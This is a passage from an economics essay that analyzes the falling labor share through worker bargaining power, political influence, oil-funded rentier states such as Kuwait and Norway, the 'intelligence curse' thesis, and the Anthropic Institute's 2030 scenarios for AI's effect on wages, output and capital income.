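| Dollars | 180 | +2.4% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.18 | −2.0% |

The economy is the same in every row. Refitting the whole equation in thousands of dollars would somewhat change the number in the last row, but for that number to be positive, the elasticity of substitution would have to be about 0.1, and Autor and Kausik estimate it at 0.92. They convert yen, pounds and kroner into euros to make countries comparable, but don't discuss why one euro should be the unit for any of them.

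They also point out that the parts of their calculation add up to within about 1 percent of actual American wage growth. This is weak support, because statisticians calculate total factor productivity as the growth left over after accounting for labor and capital. The parts would add up fairly well even if the labor share's contribution were wrong. So automation may have raised American wages while lowering labor's share, as the theorem allows, but the 16 percent figure is not good evidence that it did.

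Even a sound estimate would apply only to a competitive economy, where the labor share changes because technology or the amount of capital changes, not because firms gain market power. Autor and Kausik also note that a fall in the share can raise the average wage and still lower pay in some sectors, and that it increases inequality of income and wealth because few people own much capital. In the best case, they write, workers invest their extra pay and receive part of capital's larger share. If workers don't own much of the capital, democratic government may become less stable. They compare this case to mineral-rich countries, which often have low labor shares, very unequal wealth and rulers who answer to few people, though they name Norway as an exception.

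### Lost bargaining power

In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers reverse the usual order of events, arguing that the labor share fell because American workers had lost the power to claim part of their employers' profits.

Stansbury and Summers measure that power by labor rents, the pay workers get above what a competitive market would offer. They estimate these rents from how much more union members, employees of large firms and workers in high-paying industries earn than similar people elsewhere. Between the early 1980s and the 2010s, labor rents fell from about 12 percent of the net output of nonfinancial corporations to about 6 percent, enough to account for the fall in those companies' labor share. They blame the decline of unions, shareholders who pressed managers to cut labor costs, and, to a lesser degree, competition from abroad.

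A popular alternative explanation is that companies gained power over their customers. Stansbury and Summers object that such companies would restrict output and hire fewer people, whereas unemployment had been falling without much inflation when they wrote, before the inflation of 2021 and 2022. A loss of worker power would explain both the falling unemployment and the low inflation, because weaker workers don't push for raises even when jobs are plentiful. They also find that profits took a larger share of income in the industries where workers had lost more power. However, automation or imports could have weakened unions and raised the profit share in the same industries, and some of the extra pay that Stansbury and Summers count as rents may reflect skills that surveys don't measure.

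If they are right, the lower share brought workers no compensating gain in output. Workers who receive 60 of every 100 dollars, and lose 6 of them in bargaining, are 10 percent poorer than they would have been. Their pay may still rise from year to year as productivity grows, so workers can lose bargaining power even while real wages rise.

American workers have clearly lost organized power. Pencavel (2025), in *Three Wages and Two Prices*, recounts that union density reached its twentieth-century peak in 1953 and has mostly declined since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 470 strikes and lockouts involving at least 1,000 workers in 1952, and 5 in 2009. Pencavel also finds that real wages grew more slowly from 1980 to 2019, when density collapsed, than in the three decades before. Productivity growth slowed too, so the decline of unions can't be the whole explanation.

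Between 1983 and 2000, private-sector union membership fell by nearly half, from 16.8 percent of employees to 9 percent, but the labor share barely changed, from 63.1 percent to 62.8 percent. One reason is that labor income includes executives' salaries and bonuses. Someone who looked only at the labor share would have concluded that workers' position was about as strong in 2000 as in 1983.

### Whose preferences become policy

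Political leverage is harder to measure than union membership. The best-known attempt is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in national policy. They estimated support for each change among people with a median income and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent the economic elite. They also recorded the positions of powerful interest groups and checked whether the government made each change within four years.

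The preferences of middle-income people predict policy when considered alone. When Gilens and Page considered them together with the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, the influence of middle-income people fell almost to zero, while the other two groups each kept a substantial effect. The government adopted about 45 percent of proposals that four in five affluent people favored, and about 18 percent of those that only one in five favored.

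Critics replied that the middle and the affluent want mostly the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90 percent of the same questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that Gilens and Page's method can badly underestimate the middle's influence when the two groups' preferences are so closely related. Gilens and Page's model also explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

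The two sides are partly measuring different things. Branham and his colleagues count how often people get what they want, while Gilens and Page test whether the government acts because people want it to. Someone who agrees with a powerful neighbor can get what they want without having any influence, which becomes clear only when the two disagree. This suggests that the 185 disputed questions are the most informative, and they show a small advantage for the affluent. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, a newer comparison of many countries by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, reports a similar result.

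A low labor share did not produce this advantage, whatever its size. For most of the years Gilens and Page studied, American workers received between 60 and 64 percent of output, not much less than in the 1950s. The affluent people in their data also mostly live on salaries. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which two well-paid professionals might earn together. The labor share combines these salaries with the wages of cleaners and cashiers, so it can't show a gap in influence between the two groups. Finding out whether ordinary people's influence has declined along with the share would require repeating the study with the same method for the years since 2000.

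Voters have kept some ability to win policies they want and block ones they oppose. Congress did not raise the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour between 2009 and 2025, when the labor share was at or near its lowest, but in 2020 about 61 percent of Florida's voters approved a state minimum that would rise in steps to $15. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed diverting part of workers' Social Security contributions into private investment accounts. The plan was so unpopular that neither chamber of Congress voted on it, although his party controlled both.

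## Kuwait and Norway: high incomes that do not come from work

Most American households still live mainly on their pay, even though workers receive a smaller share of output than they used to. Kuwaiti citizens live largely on income from oil, which the state owns and a small number of people can extract. Norway's government also receives a large income from oil and gas. But Norwegians still have a parliament, while Kuwaitis lost theirs in 2024, so income without work can't fully explain how much political say citizens have.

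### How oil money reaches citizens

The table compares the two countries. The fuel export figures come from Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). The figure for oil's share of Norway's revenue comes from *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a set of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine about AI and political power.

| | Kuwait | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Output per resident, 2024 | About $32,000 | About $87,000 |
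| Fuel exports as a share of output, 1995 | 46% | 13% |
| Rough labor share, 1995 | 32% | 52% |
| Oil share of state revenue | Usually above 80% | About 30% |
| How the money reaches citizens | State jobs, subsidies, no income tax | Welfare state, partly paid for by a sovereign fund |
| Who decides how to spend it | Emir and cabinet | Elected parliament |

Output per resident understates how well Kuwaitis live, because fewer than a third of the country's residents are citizens. Output per citizen is about 100,000 dollars, but foreigners do most of the work in private companies and receive part of that output. The average citizen's income lies somewhere between output per resident and output per citizen.

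The labor shares are rough estimates, based on the assumption that workers received none of the income from fuel exports, since oil production employs few people. Their share of all other output is set at 60 percent, as in Karabarbounis's example. The estimates also depend on the price of oil. When it rises, the labor share falls, although workers are doing the same work for the same pay.

Most employed Kuwaitis work for the state. Statisticians count their salaries as labor income and value most government services at what they cost to provide. Suppose Kuwait's output is 100, of which 32 is pay, and the state then spends 20 of its oil income on new jobs that involve little work. Measured output rises to 120 and pay to 52, so the labor share rises from 32 to 43 percent. Yet a strike by the new employees would disrupt very little. In such an economy, even the labor share overstates how much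 output workers could withhold.

Norway saves most of its oil income in a fund that invests abroad. Parliament moves money from the fund into the budget, under a guideline that limits withdrawals over time to the expected real return, about 3 percent a year. Drago and Laine put the fund at over 1.7 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 per person. Three percent of that is about 9,000 dollars a year for each Norwegian, roughly a tenth of output per resident. Norwegians therefore live mostly on what they produce, and most of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil.

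Kuwait also has a sovereign fund, worth about 1 trillion dollars by outside estimates. That is roughly twice as much per citizen as Norway's fund, so the size of the fund can't explain why Norwegians have more say.

### Kuwait without a parliament

Kuwaiti citizens paid no income tax but could still elect people who blocked what the government wanted. The National Assembly, first elected in 1963, could question ministers, force them out and reject laws, while other parliaments on the Arabian Peninsula generally have fewer powers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). After Kuwait's public debt law expired in 2017, the assembly refused for years to let the government borrow under a new one.

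In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He and his cabinet took over the assembly's duties (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Kuwait*). The suspended articles included one that had barred him from suspending the others (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He also ordered an expert committee to propose constitutional amendments within six months. In March 2025 the government enacted a new debt law by decree.

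The assembly has not returned. In August 2026 the cabinet approved changes to the nationality law that remove naturalized citizens' political rights and give the state more grounds for revoking citizenship (The National, *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights*, 2026). The decree bars them from voting or standing for election (Arab Times, *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run*, 2026).

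On September 5, 2026, Kuwait's highest court of appeal sentenced at least five former members of the assembly to between one and three years in prison. The charges included spreading false news and challenging the emir's powers, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). It also overturned the acquittals of 15 people, 12 of them former members, but did not punish them. Some of the cases began with posts criticizing the government's collection of fingerprints and facial scans.

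The state has also stripped tens of thousands of people of their nationality, according to the research group Gulf House. Kuwaiti citizenship brings access to state jobs and subsidies as well as the vote, so people who lose it can lose their income and their political rights together. An engineer in an ordinary economy who loses the vote still has skills that employers will pay for.

Kuwaitis have recovered their parliament before. Emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986, and elections resumed in 1981 and 1992. The second return followed Iraq's 1990 invasion, when the ruling family, in exile and in need of its subjects' support, promised to restore the constitution. Oil dominated the economy whether or not parliament was sitting, so Kuwait's dependence on oil doesn't explain why the emir chose to govern alone in 2024, though it may have made doing so easier.

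### Why a ruler with oil need not bargain

Political scientists call countries like Kuwait rentier states. Ross, following the economist Hazem Beblawi, defines a rentier state as one that relies on rents that foreigners pay directly to its government and that only a few of its people help to generate. Rent here means income well above the cost of production.

A ruler who depends on taxes needs people to work, and can collect more if they cooperate. People can demand something in return, and historians have traced representative government in early modern England and France to such bargains. Oil revenue lets a ruler keep taxes low, which gives people one less reason to make demands. The ruler can also spend the money on jobs and favors that make people reluctant to protest, and use it to crowd out independent groups that might organize them. Ross calls these three uses of oil money the rentier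 effect.

He describes two other ways oil might hold back democracy. It can pay for soldiers and police, and it can make a country rich without the education and specialized work that elsewhere help people organize and give them bargaining power over elites. A state that doesn't need its citizens' labor or taxes has less reason to fear a strike or a tax revolt.

To support the argument, Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the traditional merchant class. But he also cites John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation had ever led people in the Middle East to demand democracy. Heavy taxes had provoked revolts there, but the revolts had not led to the creation of parliaments.

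### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross tested the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated an equation of this form:

democracy = a + b₁ × oil + b₂ × minerals + b₃ × log(income) + b₄ × Muslim share + b₅ × OECD + b₆ × earlier democracy + year effects.

The oil and minerals variables measure exports of each as a percentage of output, and OECD indicates whether a country belongs to the main club of rich countries. All the explanatory variables are measured five years before the democracy score. Ross's estimate of b₁, the coefficient on oil, is −0.035, which implies a democracy score about 1.5 points lower for a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait.

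The income term partly offsets this loss, because oil also makes a country richer. Ross imagines a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing 10 billion dollars of oil a year. If income per person was 800 dollars before the discovery, the country's democracy score falls by 0.93 points, but if it was 8,000 dollars, the score falls by only 0.16. This fits Norway, where oil did no visible harm to democracy, but it is weak evidence about Norway because the difference between poor and rich countries follows from Ross's use of the logarithm of income.

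The variables he uses to test the mechanism account for only a small part of oil's effect. Adding the share of revenue that comes from taxes on people and companies reduces the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. Adding government consumption reduces it by 7 percent, and adding military spending reduces it by 6 percent.

The larger problem is that oil states may differ from other countries in ways the equation leaves out. When Ross controls for whatever is distinctive about the Arabian Peninsula, the effect of oil shrinks by about 60 percent but remains statistically significant. He reports in a footnote that the effect is no longer significant in a fixed-effects model, which compares each country only with itself at other dates.

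Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo focused on such comparisons in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800 and a fixed-effects model of 163 countries, they found no sign that oil reduced democracy, and the estimated effect was slightly positive. They also followed 53 resource-reliant countries individually. In eight, democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher. In 19 it tended to be higher, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

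Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and made two objections. First, following oil states over time shows only whether they became more democratic. Testing whether oil slowed democratization requires comparing them with other countries. Second, oil could not have had that effect for most of the two centuries. No country produced a significant amount per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. One study that Andersen and Ross cite finds that governments received half of the profits in the early 1960s and 98 percent in 1974, after the expropriations.

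The table shows how likely a country was to become democratic in a given year. Oil producers are countries with more than 100 dollars of oil income per person, at 2007 prices.

| Period | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the rates in the last row, a dictatorship without oil had a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic during those 22 years, compared with 29 percent for one with oil. The gap was wider for countries with more than 500 dollars of oil income per person, whose yearly chance was 0.74 percent.

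The break also appears when Andersen and Ross use fixed effects, though its size depends on where they place it. If they place it after 1980, an extra 2,618 dollars of oil income per person lowers democracy by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If they place it after 1984, the loss is 4.7 points. They estimate that oil explains only about 3 percent of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984, and they acknowledge that they can't prove nationalization was the cause of the break.

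Their answer to Haber and Menaldo is persuasive for the period after the 1970s, and Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, judges the evidence that oil prolongs authoritarian rule to be robust. Oil needed few workers both before and after nationalization, but nationalization changed who received the profits. This matters for the choice between real wages and the labor share. If nationalization is the explanation, a low labor share weakened people politically only when their rulers received the income that workers did not.

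### Capital's share and the survival of democracy

Oil revenue is a special case of income that doesn't come from work. Houle (2009), in *Inequality and Democracy*, examines the general case, using capital's share of income to measure inequality. He separates the creation of a democracy from its survival because inequality should affect them differently.

Houle argues that inequality can both help and hinder democratic reform under a dictatorship, as it may have done in Britain. He adds that theories of revolt leave out how hard it is for many people to act together. In a democracy, the rich have more reason to overthrow the government if they expect it to redistribute much of their income. Consistent with this reasoning, he finds that inequality has no net effect on whether dictatorships become democratic but makes democracies more likely to collapse.

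If that is right, a falling labor share threatens people who already have the vote more than it hinders people who are trying to get it. But in *How Does Wealth Shape Societies?*, a conference draft on mostly rich countries since the nineteenth century, Ansell, Cansunar and Markgraf (2019) find that democracies are more secure where capital's share is higher. They suggest that owners of financial capital want secure property rights, which a dictator might not respect. Capital income also includes the return on housing, which many ordinary families own.

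The two studies cover different countries and reach different results, so neither settles the question. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman found that conflict between elites and masses over distribution drove less than a third of the democratic collapses they examined, which casts doubt on a simple story of rich against poor. The capital share combines income from a retired couple's house, a billionaire's shares and an emir's oil, and there is no reason to expect all three to affect democracy in the same way.

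### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply the theory of the rentier state to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten their hold on power. With AGI, companies would no longer need staff, and governments could live on taxes from AI companies. Schools, roads and fair courts would no longer earn back what they cost. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the state would have no economic reason to hire them.

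This reasoning suggests another measure to watch, the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the AI companies' share toward the Saudi oil figure as a sign that the curse had begun.

They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need people to run the army and the bureaucracy, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do those jobs too, and it would not run out.

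Drago and Laine also predict that most people would be unable to support themselves. The history of oil states supports this less than it supports a loss of political power. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both countries received just over $8,000 of resource income per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

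Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear being overthrown. Rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states, as most Gulf monarchies did. Citizens can then live well without being able to vote their rulers out, but their income depends on whether those rulers still fear them. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI, because governments could detect opponents early and use autonomous drones against an uprising.

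Norway is the obvious counterexample. Drago and Laine reply that it was a stable democracy with a capable, honest civil service long before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. They argue that few countries could copy Norway in time.

That reply is a large concession, since many of the countries where AI companies operate are already democracies, and Norway's experience is more relevant to them than Kuwait's. But Norway's experience doesn't show what happens in a democracy whose people have no economic role. About 70 percent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and employers need Norwegian workers, as British employers needed British workers throughout the period when Parliament widened the franchise. A national fund of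 AI shares would not be enough to protect people either, since Kuwait has a large fund and no parliament.

Another objection is that oil states depend on people more than the theory implies. Kuwait needs foreign workers to run its private economy, foreign customers to buy its oil and foreign armies to protect it. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

These needs give Kuwaiti citizens little leverage, because Kuwait depends mostly on people who are not its citizens. The foreign workers don't gain much leverage either. Kuwait would struggle without them as a group, but they can't vote, and the state can deport those who cause trouble and let employers recruit others.

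The need for customers is harder to dismiss, because oil is valuable only if people elsewhere have money to spend. If AI replaced workers everywhere, it is unclear who would buy what it produced. Drago and Laine answer that governments and wealthy owners could trade with one another to pursue their own goals, such as gaining territory or settling Mars. The Intelligence Curse describes this as a breakdown of the social contract. In its account, power comes from land, capital, resources and control of AI, and rulers lose their reason to invest in people.

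## The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030: a third more output, the same total pay

Oil gave Kuwait a large income that its citizens did not have to work for. AI could do something similar in an economy where most people still live on their pay. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI's possible effects on the US economy by 2030. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but workers' total pay is almost exactly the same.

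The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. The institute's leader, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Korinek and colleagues present the views as their own and assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

### How the model works

In the model, the economy consists of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Each time a task comes up, either a worker or capital does it, whichever is cheaper. AI can help a worker do the task faster, or it can do the task alone. If AI does it alone, all the money spent on the task goes to the owners of capital, even if the AI is only slightly cheaper than the worker. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so when contract reviews become cheaper, people buy more of them but spend less on them in total, and a larger part of spending goes to whatever is still expensive.

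In the scenarios, workers fall into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which are management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 percent of them. The rest work in all other occupations, such as building, driving and electrical work, and AI doesn't affect their tasks. The division is crude, since it counts nurses and other healthcare practitioners as cognitive workers.

Capital is one of two things that adjust slowly in these scenarios. Its supply grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. If investors could supply any amount of capital at the old price, all of AI's productivity gains would go to wages. Because they can't, capital owners keep part of the gains as a higher return.

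The other is the labor market. When demand for cognitive workers falls, their pay moves only halfway in a year toward the level at which all of them would have jobs, so employers lay people off. A laid-off software engineer can't easily become an electrician, so the model makes job searches outside a worker's own group less effective. In normal times such a search is 17 percent as effective as one within the group, and in the extreme scenario it is 4 percent as effective.

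The table shows results for the start of 2030. Percentages with a plus or minus sign are differences from an economy without AI, in which output grows by 2 percent a year, the labor share stays at 60 percent and unemployment stays at 3.8 percent.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work now done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
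| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

The 60 percent labor share is a conventional round figure for the whole economy and isn't comparable with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 53.0 percent. Even in the substantial scenario, the share falls by about four points in four years, nearly as much as the American labor share fell in the four decades after 1980. Workers as a group do best in that scenario. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 24 points higher than in the substantial one, but total pay is slightly lower.

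### Where the extra income goes

A short calculation approximates the labor share in the extreme scenario. Of every 100 dollars of income, labor starts with 60 and capital with 40. AI by itself does 27 percent of the work people used to do (nine tenths of 30 percent), for which they received 16.2 dollars. AI does this work for less than half the old cost, so spending on it drops to about 10.9 of every 100 dollars. That money now goes to capital, raising its share to about 50.9 percent. Demand for computers and other equipment also raises the price of renting capital by about 16 percent, and buyers can't easily switch to tasks that don't need it. This lifts capital's share to about 55 percent and leaves labor with 45.

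Labor therefore gets 45 percent of an economy that is 1.32 times as large as it would have been without AI. That is about 60 percent of output without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), which is what labor would have received anyway, so practically all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

Wages depend heavily on how fast investors can add capital. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of capital supply at 3, a fairly high value, because AI runs mostly on compute, which investors around the world finance and companies can build in a year or two. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this elasticity, and they rerun the extreme scenario with other values.

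| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Labor share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

The average wage could end up 9 percent lower or 30 percent higher than it would be without AI. The labor share falls by more than 10 points in every column. Someone who accepted the rest of the extreme scenario could predict with some confidence that the labor share would fall, but not whether pay would rise or fall.

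### Whose wages rise

In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, average wages rise in all three scenarios, but the increase is concentrated outside knowledge work. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI and about 6 percent less than they earned in mid-2026, and nearly 18 percent of them are unemployed.

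The average wage also leaves out people without jobs. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but employment is about 8 percent lower. Pay per member of the labor force, including those without a job, is therefore only about half a percent higher (1.097 × 0.916 ≈ 1.005).

The problem becomes clearer when Korinek and colleagues vary how quickly pay for cognitive work adjusts. The table gives their results for the extreme scenario. Its last column is the average wage multiplied by the number of people employed.

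| Gap in cognitive pay that closes each year | Cognitive wage | Unemployment rate | Average wage | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | −42.2% | 3.1% | +1.6% | +2.3% |
| Half | −11.5% | 11.9% | +9.7% | +0.5% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 15.2% | +11.9% | −1.4% |

The average wage is highest in the scenario with the most people out of work and the lowest total pay. In the last row, both groups of workers earn more per job than they would without AI. Even separate wage figures for each group would not show the damage, because real wages are a good measure of living standards only for people with jobs.

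### Doubts about the extreme scenario

By 2030, output in the extreme scenario grows by 15 percent a year, which would double the economy about every four and a half years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll thinks that five things would all have to go right:

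- Automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has.
- People would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
- There would have to be enough demand for all the new output.
- No major cyber incident could derail trust and investment.
- AI would have to start improving itself through automated research.

He suspects that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own part of the economy to the whole. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among those who have suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, according to an essay excerpted in OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double digit growth*. A company that sells AI benefits when people take such numbers seriously, though forecasting mass unemployment among its customers' staff is not an obvious way to sell AI.

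Moll and other outside economists commented on a draft of the paper. Some thought the extreme scenario should be read as a thought experiment, and some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks still hold research back.

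The model also assumes that companies can sell whatever they produce. If laid-off workers spent less, other businesses would lose sales and lay off staff too. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this effect, along with financial crises and catastrophic risks from AI. Unemployment could therefore be higher than their figures for a given amount of automation.

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents judged when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The researchers ran the model on the responses of the 3,259 people who answered every part. The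 median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP up 8.6 percent and a labor share of 57.2 percent. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

Respondents did not forecast wages or growth, so the survey doesn't show that the public expects a lower labor share. The results also depend on how the question about AI's abilities is worded. Based on answers about the eight tasks, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be capable of 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own jobs, the same group put the figure at 27 percent of their hours, which would make AI's reach smaller than in the modest scenario.

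### A transfer of 9 percent of GDP

Without AI, cognitive occupations would receive about 37.4 of every 100 dollars of income in 2030. In the extreme scenario, total income is 132 dollars instead of 100, but these occupations receive 25.8 dollars, 31 percent less than without AI. Making up their loss would take 11.6 dollars, or about 9 percent of GDP, which is roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together. Owners and other workers could pay for it and still have about 50 percent more than they would without AI.

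The 9 percent probably overstates cognitive workers' losses in the model, because it is based on the payroll of their old occupations. Nearly 14 percent of all workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). Those who find work in other occupations earn the higher wages there. But in the model they earn the full wage of their new occupation from the first day, whereas in reality displaced workers who change occupations usually take a pay cut.

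Compensation is affordable only if AI adds a lot to output. Korinek and colleagues also describe a case in which AI is no more capable or widely used than in the substantial scenario, but does 90 percent of its work alone and creates no new tasks for people. Capital is also in short supply. In this case, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, total pay falls, and protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of that gain.

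Clark told NPR that growth as large as in the extreme scenario would give policymakers options that are "unimaginable today", and that they should get ready to spend. But in its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) warns that the United States taxes labor more heavily than capital, so tax revenue shrinks as a share of the economy when income moves from workers to owners. Both claims can be right. If the government took 30 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income, revenue in the extreme scenario would rise from 24 dollars to 29 but fall from 24 percent of total income to 22. The extra 5 dollars would pay for less than half of the transfer, so Congress would have to raise taxes, probably on the people whose incomes had grown most.

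Whether workers could make it do so depends on their leverage, and the model does not include politics. Korinek and colleagues point out that transfers of this size in response to new technology have no precedent. They note that after competition from Chinese imports hurt parts of the United States, compensation mostly did not happen on its own.

The cognitive workers who need the transfer would have lost much of their power to win it by striking. Their occupations' share of total income falls from 37 percent to about 20, so a small walkout would reduce output by about half the percentage it would without AI. The share of other occupations rises from 23 percent to 26, and employers pay a third more for their work because they can't replace it. Workers in these occupations, such as builders and electricians, would be in a stronger position than before, but they might have to help pay for the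 transfer. The labor share of 45 percent combines the two groups, so it doesn't show this difference.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* anticipates a political fight over who benefits. Cognitive workers, who are a majority of the workforce, would still have their votes. The British Chartists were also numerous and won nothing while the powerful were united against them, but they were asking for the vote, which Americans already have. Owners would have 81 percent more income to spend on influencing the outcome.

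Workers would depend less on winning that fight if they already owned some of the capital. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all Americans, which the government could fund partly with shares in AI companies. It wants the accounts to start before any disruption is visible because they need time to grow, and it concedes that they can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon. In case unemployment rises above historical peaks, Anthropic lists possible taxes and payments, including a universal basic income, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

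The stronger position of builders and electricians might not last either. It depends on the assumption that AI won't automate physical work, and Korinek and colleagues end their projections in 2030 largely because robots may do so after that.

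## Explosive growth: when wages keep rising and when they collapse

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios stop in 2030, and their fastest growth is 15 percent a year. Other models extend to economies where machines can do nearly every task. Growth there may become explosive, often defined as 30 percent or more a year, compared with the usual 2 to 3 percent in rich countries. In that case, the labor share nearly always falls toward zero, while wages can multiply or fall by more than half.

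### Tenfold wages and a 6 percent share

Take a standard production function, in which output Y depends on capital K and labor L:

Y^r = aK^r + bL^r, where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and a and b are constants. Suppose that σ is above 1 and that neither the number of workers nor technology changes, so all growth comes from adding machines. (With σ below 1 such growth would run out, because a shortage of workers would cap output.) In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. Differentiating both sides with respect to L, and using the fact that 1 − r = 1/σ, gives

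wage = b × (Y ÷ L)^(1/σ).

Multiplying the wage by L and dividing by Y gives

labor share = b × (Y ÷ L)^(1/σ − 1).

The wage is therefore proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1/σ. When σ is above 1, the exponent in the second equation is negative, so the labor share shrinks toward zero as output grows. The table shows the effect of a 100-fold increase in output when the labor share starts at 60 percent.

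| Elasticity of substitution | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | × 40 | 24% |
| 2 | × 10 | 6% |
| 5 | × 2.5 | 1.5% |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | 0.6% |

At 30 percent growth a year, output rises 100-fold in about 18 years. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, wages rise 14 percent every year, more than five times as fast as American pay rose in the postwar boom. Capital income grows 235-fold over the 18 years, from two thirds of total wages to almost 16 times total wages.

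In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, since revised), Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If newcomers have exactly the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their original level once investors have supplied equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ even slightly, both groups gain from specializing, and the existing workers' total pay rises, though those whose skills the newcomers share can still lose.

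The fall in the labor share is a more general result than the rise in wages. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the share falls toward zero in every canonical model of automation and growth if automation goes far enough. Machines that can do everything people can, and that outnumber them, will together earn more for their owners than people earn. But the share gets close to zero only if capital substitutes perfectly for labor or accumulates without bound, as *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out. Trammell and Korinek describe an exception in which machines build more machines by themselves but making consumer goods still needs people, with an elasticity of substitution between machines and people of exactly 1. Consumption then grows fast while the labor share stays constant. They set this case aside because it depends on that exact value.

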